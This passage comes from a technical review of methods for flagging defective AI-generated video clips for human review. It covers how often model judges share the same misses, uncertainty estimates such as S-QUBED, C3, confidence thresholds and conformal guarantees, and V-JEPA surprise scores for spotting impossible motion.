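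*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the judges and the task, and neither study measured it for video. If two video judges each missed 30% of defects and their errors were independent, both would miss 9% of defects. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss 17%, and split verdicts would not reveal those defects.

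Video judges may share a tendency to miss sound that lags behind the picture. Diao and colleagues inserted defects into finished videos and had Argon judge 15 videos with each defect, without telling it that anything was wrong. Its written reports mentioned black frames, a blurred picture, a soundtrack from another task and swapped halves in all 15 cases each, and a stretch of silence in seven of 15. When the researchers delayed the sound by half a second or by one and a half seconds, none of the 30 reports mentioned the delay, and many praised the synchronisation.

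So far, this shows a blind spot in only one panel. Flash comes from the same company and receives the same kind of input, so it may well miss the delay too, but the split panel uses a different model for sound and might catch it. Running the same videos through all three panels would be an easy way to check. A team could run the same test on its own judges, using the defects it worries about most.

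The test also revealed misses that a better triage rule could avoid. Argon's reports mentioned every mirrored picture and every pair of swapped halves, yet most of the rubric checks that should have failed still passed. A program that reads only the verdicts would overlook defects that the judge had already described.

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between model judgments to help label posts containing images and text for a content moderation test. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 for two judgments each and sent every case without four matching answers to experts, who removed those that remained ambiguous. The experts also audited a random 300 of the unanimous cases, because all four judgments could share the same mistake.

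## Uncertainty estimates: S-QUBED, C3 and confidence thresholds

Comparing judges requires at least two, but a team can also look for signs of uncertainty in a single model, either the generator that made a clip or the judge that scored it. S-QUBED measures how much a generator's videos vary when it runs many times on one prompt. C3 adds a small network to a generator to estimate how likely each part of each frame is to be accurate. A third method asks a judge how confident it is in its answer. None of the tests described here had people look for defects in generated clips, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well these methods would work for triage.

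### S-QUBED: many videos from one prompt

*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) describes a generator that was prompted for a video of "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach. It made a video of Albert Einstein, and nothing in the output warned that this might be the wrong person. S-QUBED is designed to provide that warning. It needs only prompts and finished videos, so in principle it also works on commercial generators whose inner workings are secret.

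A generator's videos can vary because the prompt is vague. "A cat doing something" could mean a cat that eats, jumps or meows. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the generator has learned. If its training videos showed only cats and dogs, a request for a roaring lion might produce a large cat meowing in a park on one run and a cat barking in a forest on the next.

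S-QUBED estimates the two kinds separately:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt as ten more detailed prompts that all fit the original.
2. An embedding model turns each detailed prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. The spread of these ten vectors gives the aleatoric uncertainty.
3. The generator makes ten videos from each detailed prompt, and another model turns the videos into vectors. The average spread within each group of ten gives the epistemic uncertainty.

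To measure spread, a program fits a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. Its parameter κ is large when the vectors point almost the same way. The entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is:

*h* = −log *C*(κ) − κ*R*(κ)

*C*(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *R*(κ) is the average cosine of the angle between a vector and the mean direction. Entropy falls as κ rises. If *V* is the video, *Z* the detailed prompt and ℓ the original prompt, the total is:

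*h*(*V* | ℓ) = *h*(*V* | *Z*) + *h*(*Z* | ℓ)

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. But the paper's proof derives the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt, not the entropy of the video alone. If the language model wrote four equally likely versions of a prompt and all four led to the same video, the sum would still include two bits of uncertainty from the wording. Each term is still meaningful separately, but their sum can exaggerate how much the videos vary.

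### What the S-QUBED tests found

Mei and colleagues ran S-QUBED on Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from NVIDIA. They took prompts from Panda-70M and VidGen-1M, two large collections of videos with text descriptions, so every prompt had an existing video to compare with. They measured accuracy by how similar the generated and existing videos were according to CLIP, a model that represents the content of images as vectors.

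They then used Kendall's tau to test whether prompts with higher uncertainty had lower accuracy. Tau is the number of prompt pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A useful uncertainty estimate should give a negative value. This is a looser test of calibration than checking whether a stated confidence of 80% means being right 80% of the time, because it only checks the order.

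All the correlations were negative. The table gives their confidence levels, where a higher level means that chance is a less likely explanation.

| Collection | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda-70M | 99% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| VidGen-1M | 89.9% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

Only two of the six reach the usual 95% standard. A confidence level is also a poor guide to how strong a correlation is, so a team can't use these figures to estimate how many more bad clips it would find by reviewing the most uncertain prompts first.

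The choice of CLIP makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers tried four measures of accuracy on ten prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, and chose CLIP because it was the only one that fell significantly as vagueness rose. But a vague prompt lowers the CLIP score even when the video has no flaws. For example, a flawless video of a cat jumping will score poorly against a reference video of a cat eating. Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because vague prompts lead to videos unlike the reference.

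If a prompt has high aleatoric uncertainty, someone should probably rewrite it before anyone watches more clips. High epistemic uncertainty is a better reason to review the clips. However, S-QUBED scores the prompt as a whole, so reviewers can't use it to find the worst of the 100 videos or to decide which second to watch.

Generating 100 videos per prompt also takes a lot of computation. Checking one clip from each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 extra generations. The researchers say they could not test Google's Veo 3 because it allowed only 5 to 20 videos a month. At 20 a month, a single prompt would have taken five months. Even without a quota, if each clip takes a minute to generate, checking one prompt would use 100 minutes of machine time to save a reviewer a few minutes. The method makes more sense for a prompt template that a company plans to use thousands of times.

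### C3: a confidence map for every frame

C3, from the same group at Princeton, avoids repeated generation. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) built it for generators that predict what a robot's camera will see, given a starting picture and a list of the robot's movements. The training data include recordings of what really happened, so a program can measure where each generated video goes wrong.

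The generator works on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, in which each small patch of a frame becomes a few numbers. C3 adds a probe, a small network that reads the generator's internal activity and outputs a probability *q* for each of these numbers. The correct answer *y* for training the probe is:

*y* = 1 if |generated value − true value| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε sets how much error an output can have and still count as accurate. In the most flexible version of C3, a user can change it after training.

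The training penalty encourages the probe to give probabilities that match how often patches are accurate. One penalty the researchers used is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)². If a patch is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty for answering *q* is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Scoring rules whose average penalty is lowest only at the true probability are called strictly proper. Training the probe does not alter the generator, and video quality stayed about the same.

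A program converts the probabilities into colours and decodes them into a heatmap for each frame, using the same decoder that turns the latent into a picture. In one example, a robot reached for a pot and a green object appeared from nowhere in its gripper, then changed shape and colour. The heatmap marked that region as uncertain. Heatmaps also marked as uncertain a carrot that appeared from nowhere and a soft toy that deformed impossibly.

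### Calibration is not the same as finding errors

The researchers measured calibration by sorting predictions into 20 groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were accurate. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, was 0.073 on 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot videos. The largest gap in any group was 0.174.

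They also recorded 50 new robot runs under conditions that differed from the training data, ten for each of five changes: unfamiliar objects in the background, different lighting, extra clutter, new objects or arrangements to grasp, and something attached to the gripper, such as a towel. The expected calibration error was 0.100, which is encouraging because the mathematical argument for calibration applies only to data like the training data. This is an average over 50 runs in one toy kitchen, though. The paper supports its claim to detect unfamiliar inputs with calibration figures and example maps, but a team would also need to know how many unfamiliar runs and how many ordinary ones a given threshold would flag.

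Good calibration alone does not make a useful ranking. If 90% of patches are accurate, a probe that assigns 90% confidence to every patch is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a reviewer no reason to look at one patch before another. The correlation between confidence and actual error is more informative for ranking. On Bridge, another collection of robot videos, it was −0.373 for a version of C3 with a fixed threshold and −0.172 for the flexible version. On DROID it was −0.149. Patches with higher confidence tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was weak.

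The researchers also tested the idea behind S-QUBED, measuring uncertainty by the variation among several generated videos. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with error. In the same comparison, C3 had a correlation of −0.36, which is negative because C3 measures confidence. Repeated generation was therefore slightly more informative, but C3 needed only one video.

This test counts any difference from the recording as an error, including many that a reviewer would not call a defect. If the real robot pushed a cup to the left and the generated robot pushed it slightly further, the patch is inaccurate even though the video looks fine. C3 also marked areas hidden behind the robot's arm, where the generator had to fill in unseen content. Marking these areas is useful for planning a robot's movements, but someone checking an ad would waste time on them.

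Applying C3 to ordinary text-to-video clips would be harder. C3 needs access to the generator's internal activity, which rules out most commercial services. It also needs a true video to train against, and a prompt such as "a dog runs on a beach" has no single true video. A team might train a similar probe on defects people have marked, but that would take many marked clips and a new test.

### From a map to clips and moments

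A confidence map contains far more numbers than a reviewer can use, so a program has to combine them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, did this to choose training data for another robot video generator. They trained a C3-style probe with about 8 million parameters, against 2.3 billion in the generator, and defined the risk of a patch as 1 − *q*. They then proposed three scores for a whole video:

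- Mean risk is the average over all patches and frames.
- Tail risk is the average over only the riskiest patches in the video.
- Persistent risk first averages the riskiest patches within each frame, then averages the frames with the highest results.

The scores can rank clips in different orders. In this invented example, each clip has ten frames of 100 patches. Tail risk uses the riskiest 1% of patches in the clip. Persistent risk scores each frame by its five riskiest patches, then uses the five highest-scoring frames.

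| Clip | Patch risks | Mean | Tail | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly blurred throughout | 0.10 everywhere | **0.100** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Label garbled for two frames | 0.90 in five patches of two frames, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.059 | **0.90** | 0.39 |
| Misshapen hand throughout | 0.60 in five patches of every frame, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.078 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

A team that worries about brief but serious defects should rank clips by tail risk, because mean risk would put the garbled label last. Persistent risk gives more weight to defects that stay on screen. It may also be less sensitive to a single noisy frame, but it can rank a short defect below a milder one that lasts, as the table shows.

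The same calculation can select moments. The five riskiest patches in each frame average 0.90 for the two frames with the garbled label and 0.05 for the other eight, so a program could open the video at those two frames. In a longer clip, it could join neighbouring high-risk frames into segments and include a little video before and after each. The map would also show the reviewer which part of the picture to check.

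Liu and colleagues used the scores to decide which robot tasks needed more training examples, and nobody reviewed the selected moments. They found high risk mainly around robot arms, handled objects, points of contact and hidden areas. Defects are likely in these places, but a ranking that always picks the moment of contact may be little better than watching every grasp.

### Letting a judge abstain

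The cheapest signal is the confidence that a judge states along with its answer. A program can accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to people. Two numbers describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of all questions on which the program accepts the judge's answer.
- Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the judge's confidence is informative, also lowers risk. In triage, the flag rate is 100% minus coverage.

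*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this on 300 multiple-choice questions about recorded videos of everyday activities, not on defect review. A typical question asks how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, and the model chooses from five answers. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now several generations old. It received 15 to 18 frames per video and returned an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.

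| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 70 |
| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 47 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 18 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 17 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 1 |

The last column follows from the others. At a threshold of 0.71, the program would send just over a third of the questions to people and catch 52 of the 70 wrong answers, about twice as many as it would catch by sending a random third. The score is therefore useful for choosing what people review, and collecting it takes almost no extra work.

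The threshold gives only coarse control over coverage because the model mostly used a few round confidence values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, while moving it to 0.92 cut coverage from 63% to 17%. A team with time to review half its clips could not set a threshold that selects half. It would have to choose at random among the clips with a confidence of 0.9, or rank them by another score.

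Risk also counts every wrong answer equally, whether a defect judge passes a bad clip or fails a good one. If most clips are good, a low overall error rate can hide many missed defects, so a team would need to calculate recall separately.

### Fewer frames, nearly the same confidence

Ortiz then gave the model only six frames per video. The error rate without a threshold rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, but the median confidence stayed at 0.9. At the threshold of 0.71, risk remained about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has, because removing two thirds of the frames reduced average confidence by only about 3%.

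That comparison overstates the problem. Confidence should reflect the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and many questions could still be answered from six. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and average confidence by 2.8, so the two fell roughly together. The threshold also sent more questions to people and kept the error rate steady, as a team would want. With six frames, the model got the question about the dogs wrong, but its confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.70, just low enough for the threshold to catch the error.

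The results are more worrying when separated by question type. At the same threshold, the program accepted fewer answers about causes and the order of events, and a larger share of those it accepted were right. For questions that asked only for a description, it accepted 81 of 100 answers in both conditions, but the number of wrong answers among them rose from 6 to 11. The numbers are small, but they show that a threshold can stop working for one type of question even when the overall rate is steady.

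In a separate run, Ortiz measured confidence by having the model answer with a single letter and recording the probability it gave to its preferred letter. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.861. A model's internal probability is therefore not necessarily more reliable than the confidence it states.

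For triage, the threshold should be set again whenever the judge's input changes. A company might give the judge fewer frames to save money, or start making longer videos while keeping the number of frames the same. Either change could alter how many clips reviewers receive and what kinds of error get past them.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold chosen by trial and error has no guaranteed error rate on new clips. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a given kind of error below a limit on average. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended these methods to generative models and tested them on images, text answers, chatbots and web agents, but not on video.

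Suppose a team wants no more than 5% of all clips to be both defective and passed without review. People label 199 clips, and the team records the judge's confidence in each. A program then raises the confidence threshold until at most 9 of the 199 clips are defective and still pass. The limit is 9 because the method requires at least 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190 of the labelled clips to have some other outcome, where the added 1 accounts for the next, unlabelled clip. The probability that this next clip is both defective and passed is then at most 5%.

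The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate. With a useless judge, the program would raise the threshold until people reviewed enough clips to meet the limit, or all of them. A better judge lets people meet the same limit by reviewing fewer clips.

The 5% is an average over many possible clips and labelled sets, so the rate can be much higher for one type of prompt, such as those asking for people. It is also a share of all clips, so if 10% of clips are defective, letting through 5% of the total means missing half the defects. A team that cares mainly about recall should choose the threshold by counting how many labelled defective clips it flags.

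The method also assumes that the labelled clips and the new clip are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. This usually holds if the generator, mix of prompts and judge are the same for all the clips. A new generator breaks the assumption because its clips may contain different defects or receive different confidence scores. The guarantee then no longer applies, even if the new generator is better, so the team needs a new set of labels.

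Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that people can supply the labels when no program can. Ten people judged whether generated images were near-copies of training images. The method then selected from images made with increasingly altered prompts so that, on average, at least a preset share of raters would say the selected image was not a copy. The same approach could use reviewers' opinions of clips, but the guarantee would then partly reflect how much reviewers disagree.

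### When a model is confidently wrong

Uncertainty estimates can point reviewers only to errors that come with high uncertainty. If a generator is asked for ten videos of Jeff Einstein and shows Albert Einstein in all of them, the videos will be very similar and S-QUBED's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be low. Clips will therefore look safer when the generator repeats the same mistake more consistently.

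Current generators often produce similar outcomes when the outcomes should vary. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on 50 scenes, giving each generator the same starting picture and action 50 times per scene. Half the scenes had known odds, such as a coin toss. Each generator was scored by its distance from those odds, so landing on heads 70% of the time instead of 50% would score 20. Average scores ranged from 20.5 for Cosmos 3 Super to 43.1 for HappyHorse. In the other scenes, which had several possible endings but no known odds, the generators showed between 42% and 72% of the possible endings on average. These averages leave out scenes in which too few videos had a readable ending.

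A coin toss also shows a problem with how S-QUBED divides uncertainty. Even the most detailed prompt leaves the result of a fair toss open, so a good generator should show heads about half the time. S-QUBED would count this variation as epistemic, meaning that it comes from the generator's lack of knowledge. A generator that always showed heads would appear to have less epistemic uncertainty. A team that first reviewed the prompts whose videos varied most could therefore spend its time on correct videos of chance events.

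C3 partly answers the objection. Its probe learns from actual errors, so if a generator draws the same gripper wrongly every time, the probe can learn to predict an error there even though repeated videos would match. But this works only for mistakes that resemble those in its training data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) similarly notes that in robot planning, uncertainty estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a team needs them most.

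Judges have the same weakness. *VideoHEDGE* (2026) tested whether uncertainty could reveal false answers to questions about football videos. In several settings, measures based on the original videos did little better than chance, because the models gave false answers confidently and consistently. The method therefore also checks how the answers vary when the video is distorted. A team could try something similar with a defect judge by removing half the frames or covering the product. If the judge still passes the clip with the same confidence, that confidence is probably weak evidence about the missing part.

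## V-JEPA surprise scores as detectors of impossible motion

A surprise score measures how far a clip departs from what a model predicted would come next. The model learned to make these predictions from recorded video, and it is separate from the generator or judge that supplies the uncertainty estimates described so far. If a ball rolls behind a box and never comes out, the score should rise when the ball was due to reappear. The method needs only the finished clip, so it also works on clips from commercial generators.

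Most tests of the idea use V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a family of models from Meta. In these tests, surprise scores have helped researchers choose the best of several clips made from the same prompt, but a single threshold applied to different scenes did little better than guessing.

### How a program calculates surprise

V-JEPA predicts a representation of video rather than its pixels. The representation is a set of numbers that a network called an encoder calculates from small patches of video. During training, a program hides large blocks of a recorded video, and a second network, the predictor, learns to fill in the representation of the hidden parts. This training favours numbers that describe predictable things, such as where an object is, over fine detail. A model that had to predict every pixel would make large errors even on good footage, because nobody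 can predict details such as the exact ripples on a pond.

To score a clip, a program hides what comes next. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define surprise at time *t* in this way, with the notation slightly simplified here:

*S*(*t*) = ‖*p*(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*x*, *y*)‖₁

Here *x* is a short run of frames starting at *t*, called the context, and *y* is the run of frames that follows. The encoder *f* turns the context into numbers, which the predictor *p* uses to predict the numbers for *y*. The encoder *g* processes both runs and keeps only the numbers for *y*. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and those from *g*, although in practice people usually take the average.

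The program then moves this window along the clip and repeats the calculation. Garrido and colleagues mostly used 16-frame windows and moved them two frames at a time. At 7.5 frames per second, the rate they used for one test, each window covers about two seconds and a new one starts roughly every quarter of a second, so a five-second clip gets about a dozen scores. A peak narrows the location to a second or two, not to an exact frame. A label that is garbled throughout the clip may cause no peak, because the garbled text is already part of the context.

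### Average surprise for pairs, maximum surprise for single clips

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them a possible event and an impossible one and measuring which they look at for longer. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the equivalent test. The two videos in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained something impossible, and V-JEPA passed if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video.

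V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes with objects and screens. It did so in 66% of pairs in GRASP, also simulated, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Chance is 50%. These figures use the context length that worked best for each type of violation, so they are best-case results. Two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than chance when asked which video was impossible, but both are now several generations old.

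A reviewer rarely has a flawless copy of the same clip to compare with, so Garrido and colleagues also tested single videos on a larger, private part of IntPhys, with 3,600 videos for each type of violation. The table gives error rates for their largest model. For single videos, the error rate is the chance that an impossible video scores lower than a possible one drawn at random.

| Violation | Pairs, average surprise | Pairs, maximum surprise | Single videos, average surprise | Single videos, maximum surprise | Single videos, people |
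|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes or appears | 0.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Object changes shape | 0.0% | 4.4% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Object jumps to another place | 0.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

Average surprise is almost perfect at identifying the impossible video in a pair but poor at judging single videos, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. On the smaller, public part of IntPhys, making an object vanish or appear raised a video's average surprise by 0.008 compared with the matching possible video. But average surprise also varied among the possible videos, with a standard deviation of 0.016, about twice the effect of the violation. Comparing the videos in a pair cancels out the differences between scenes, because both videos show the same scene.

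Maximum surprise helps with single videos because a brief violation affects only a few windows. Suppose a busy street scores between 0.56 and 0.60, with an average of 0.58. A quiet room scores 0.52 in nine windows and 0.64 in the tenth, when a cup vanishes. The room's average is 0.53, so a reviewer would see the street first if the videos were ranked by average surprise, but the room first if they were ranked by maximum surprise.

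For triage, a team choosing between several versions of one clip should compare their average surprise, and a team checking unrelated clips should start with those that have the highest maximum surprise. Even with the maximum, about a fifth to a third of comparisons between single videos are wrong. A smaller V-JEPA was nearly as good as the large one on pairs when it used the average, but its error rate on single videos was about 40% with either measure.

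Harmless events can also raise maximum surprise, such as an object entering the picture, which is hard to predict from earlier frames. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues reduced these false peaks by calculating surprise with several context lengths for each starting frame and keeping the lowest value. Surprise would presumably peak at every cut in an ad with several scenes, so a program would need to find the cuts first and score each scene separately.

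The score also misses some kinds of violation. In GRASP, the smaller V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that passed through each other, failed to react to a collision or changed colour. The score could therefore easily miss a hand that goes through a table. It also works poorly when an event depends on something much earlier in the video. *IntPhys 2* (2025) measured surprise throughout a scene in which a ball disappears behind a moving screen. Surprise rose when the ball entered and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, almost 200 frames after the relevant evidence, surprise was no higher in the impossible video than in the possible one.

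### WMReward: choosing among clips of the same prompt

The best evidence on generated video comes from WMReward, a method described in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured surprise with a newer model, V-JEPA 2, as one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representations, averaged over all windows. They generated up to 16 clips from the same input and kept the one with the lowest average surprise (best-of-N selection). They also steered the generator towards lower surprise while it was producing a clip.

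The paper's formulas are confusing because they select the clip with the highest reward, but the printed reward rises as the clip departs further from the prediction. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, explicitly keeps the clip with the lowest average surprise.

The main test was PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that gives a generator the start of a filmed physical event and compares its five-second continuation with what happened. Higher scores mean that where and when things moved matched the recording more closely.

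| Generator and input | Ordinary clip | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| MAGI-1, one picture | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Wan2.2, one picture | 38.3 | 44.4 | not tested |
| Sora 2, one picture | 42.3 | 46.4 | not possible |

The best version officially scored 62.64 and won a PhysicsIQ competition in 2025. Nearly all the improvement came from selection, as steering without it changed MAGI-1's scores by 0.2 points or less. This is encouraging for triage, because selection only ranks finished clips. It also doesn't need many candidates. For a fourth generator, choosing the best of four clips gave 80% of the improvement from choosing the best of 16.

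Selecting clips with a VLM worked much less well. When Qwen3-VL was used to select clips by whether they obeyed the laws of physics, MAGI-1's score fell by 0.8 points on video input and rose by 0.4 on picture input. But Qwen3-VL was a small, 8-billion-parameter model answering a single yes-or-no question, so this result is weak evidence about the larger judges in *VibeVideoBench*.

The difference was smaller when people judged the clips. Five annotators compared ordinary clips with clips that the researchers had both steered and selected. With neutral votes excluded, the annotators judged the selected clips more physically plausible in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the generator and test. The paper reports an overall improvement of 11.4%. This is the gap between 55.7% and 44.3% in the most favourable of four cases, after averaging the results for plausibility, visual quality and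 match to the prompt.

A second set of figures in the paper shows stronger preferences, up to 69.6% for plausibility. These figures count each neutral vote as half a win, but with the same votes, that can only move a result closer to 50%, so it doesn't explain the stronger preferences. The researchers may have taken the majority vote on each pair first, but the paper doesn't say so. The 53% to 59% range is therefore safer to use.

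Selection can also make clips follow their prompts less closely. On VideoPhy, a set of written prompts about physical events, an automated judge passed 25.0% of MAGI-1's ordinary clips for physics and 33.1% of its steered and selected ones. The share it passed for following the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. V-JEPA never receives the prompt, so a predictable clip that leaves out the requested action can score better than a less predictable clip that includes it. In the human comparisons, the match to the prompt fell slightly for one generator and rose slightly for the other.

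The VideoPhy figures also show that the best clip of a group may not be good enough. Two thirds of the selected clips still failed on physics, at least according to the automated judge. Yuan and colleagues found that selection often failed to fix sudden events, such as a bottle overflowing or a match bursting a balloon. They acknowledge that surprise reflects more than a video's physics.

### A test with falling and stopping balls

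Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether impossible events reliably receive higher surprise scores. They simulated a ball falling towards a small platform, which was either solid or split by a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is impossible over the gap, and falling is impossible through the solid platform. Each motion is therefore possible with one platform and impossible with the other, which separates the effect of the motion on the score from the effect of breaking physical laws.

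The researchers built 256 configurations with different ball sizes, starting positions, cameras and colours. They rendered all four cases for each configuration three times: with the original colours, with a colour shift throughout, and with a colour shift that began partway through. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted the remaining three seconds.

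On average, surprise was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the gap and on the solid platform. This is the right order over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and the impossible clips scored 0.0069 higher than the lawful ones. On the platform, where falling is impossible, the impossible clips scored 0.0067 lower. The two clips in each comparison have the same first second, so V-JEPA made the same prediction for both. For the platform clips, that prediction was closer to a ball passing through solid material than to a ball landing on it.

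Hristov and colleagues then chose a threshold on 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. The table gives the results for clips with the original colours. Balanced accuracy averages the share of impossible clips flagged and the share of lawful clips passed, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the chance that a random impossible clip scores higher than a random lawful one.

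| Setting | Lawful clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | Impossible scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 8% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 88% |
| Both together | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 50% |

Despite its combined recall of 77%, the threshold is only slightly better than random selection because it also flags most lawful clips. Suppose a collection of 1,000 such clips contains 100 impossible ones, with both settings equally common. The threshold would flag about 77 of the impossible clips and about 620 lawful ones. A reviewer who watched the same number of clips chosen at random would find about 70 impossible ones.

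Changing the colours made little difference to the combined result. Balanced accuracy was 52.4% when the colours were shifted throughout and 51.5% when the shift began partway through. A new threshold would not make the scores work in the solid setting either, because nearly all the lawful clips there scored higher than nearly all the impossible ones. Reversing the rule would work there, but a team would need to know in advance that the platform was solid.

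All the clips came from one kind of simulated scene, with few cameras, colours and lighting conditions, so the percentages don't predict how many false flags a team would get on generated ads. The test does show that some kinds of motion can get higher scores whether or not they are possible.

V-JEPA 2 may still contain some information about physics that its surprise score doesn't capture. In a separate test on the IntPhys 2 benchmark, Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations, and the classifier correctly distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but much too unreliable for approving clips.

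### Still frames and misplaced peaks

Hristov and colleagues also tested whether surprise scores depend on motion. They split 192 simulated videos from the Physion++ collection, showing colliding objects, toppling dominoes and pushed objects, into 16-frame windows. For each window, they made three still versions by repeating its first, middle or last frame. On average, about 84% of a video's original windows scored no higher than the average of their still versions. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a window contains strange motion, or any motion.

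This test used a smaller V-JEPA 2 and a different calculation. The encoder processed the whole window before the program separated past from future, so information about the future could affect the prediction. The result shows a problem with this scoring method, which the falling-ball test did not use.

*PAVXploreRL* (2026), which trains a generator of robot videos, found that a reward based on V-JEPA tended to be higher for static, clean-looking videos, and added a penalty to counter this. *PhysForce* (2026) counts prediction error only in the parts of the picture that change, and filters out clips that are static, excessively dynamic or visually degraded. Whether stillness raises or lowers surprise seems to depend on the videos and on how surprise is calculated, so a team should run a few frozen clips through its own system before trusting the scores.

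Surprise can also be high in the wrong part of a video, which is a problem when choosing which seconds to review. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible in pairs of possible and impossible videos. They then compared two verdicts on each pair, one based on surprise across the whole picture after the violation began and the other based only on surprise in the patches that showed the violation.

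For one small V-JEPA trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children, surprise across the whole picture and surprise in the marked patches pointed to different videos in 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the whole picture gave the right answer and the marked patches gave the wrong one, so a reviewer who looked where surprise was highest could have missed the violation. In the other 24, the marked patches gave the right answer, but surprise in the rest of the picture outweighed it.

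The figure comes from an early stage of training, when the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs with either method. By the end of training, the two methods gave the same verdict on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still near 50%. Results for other models were mixed. When the violation was an object breaking off its continuous path, using only the marked patches lowered accuracy from about 80% to 54% for another small V-JEPA, but raised it from about 68% to 73% for a much larger one. The method also requires knowing where the violation is, so it can be used to test a score but not to search for defects.

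The moment of highest surprise is also an uncertain guide to where a defect is. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compared frame-by-frame surprise in examples of possible and impossible videos and found that the curves looked much alike. With curves this similar, a verdict based on average surprise depends on small differences that noise can reverse. In a pilot test on ten videos, Hristov and colleagues found that the segment with the highest surprise always contained substantial motion. A program that sends reviewers to the peak may therefore show them the moment with the most motion, whether or not it contains a defect.

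### Why selection can work when a threshold fails

A surprise score depends on how hard the scene is to predict, what happens in it, and noise. When Yuan and colleagues compare 16 clips from the same input, the scene's difficulty is roughly the same for all of them and mostly cancels out. With a single threshold for different scenes, it doesn't cancel out, so a physically possible clip of a harder scene can score higher than an impossible clip of an easier one.

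Other successful tests also compared closely matched videos. *Proprio* (2026) calculated a related score from a generator's own prediction error and tested it on 45 pairs, each containing a real recording and a flawed generated clip of the same event. The recording scored better in 37 pairs. The researchers hand-picked pairs with clear failures, so less obvious defects would probably be harder to detect. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) later applied WMReward to three generators, including MiniMax H3, and again used it to choose among 16 clips generated from the same input.

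But differences between scenes explain only part of the conflict. Hristov and colleagues compared two endings of the same solid-platform scene, and the impossible ending still had the lower surprise score on average. If a generator made 16 clips of a ball dropping onto a solid platform, choosing the clip with the lowest score could favour those in which the ball fell through.

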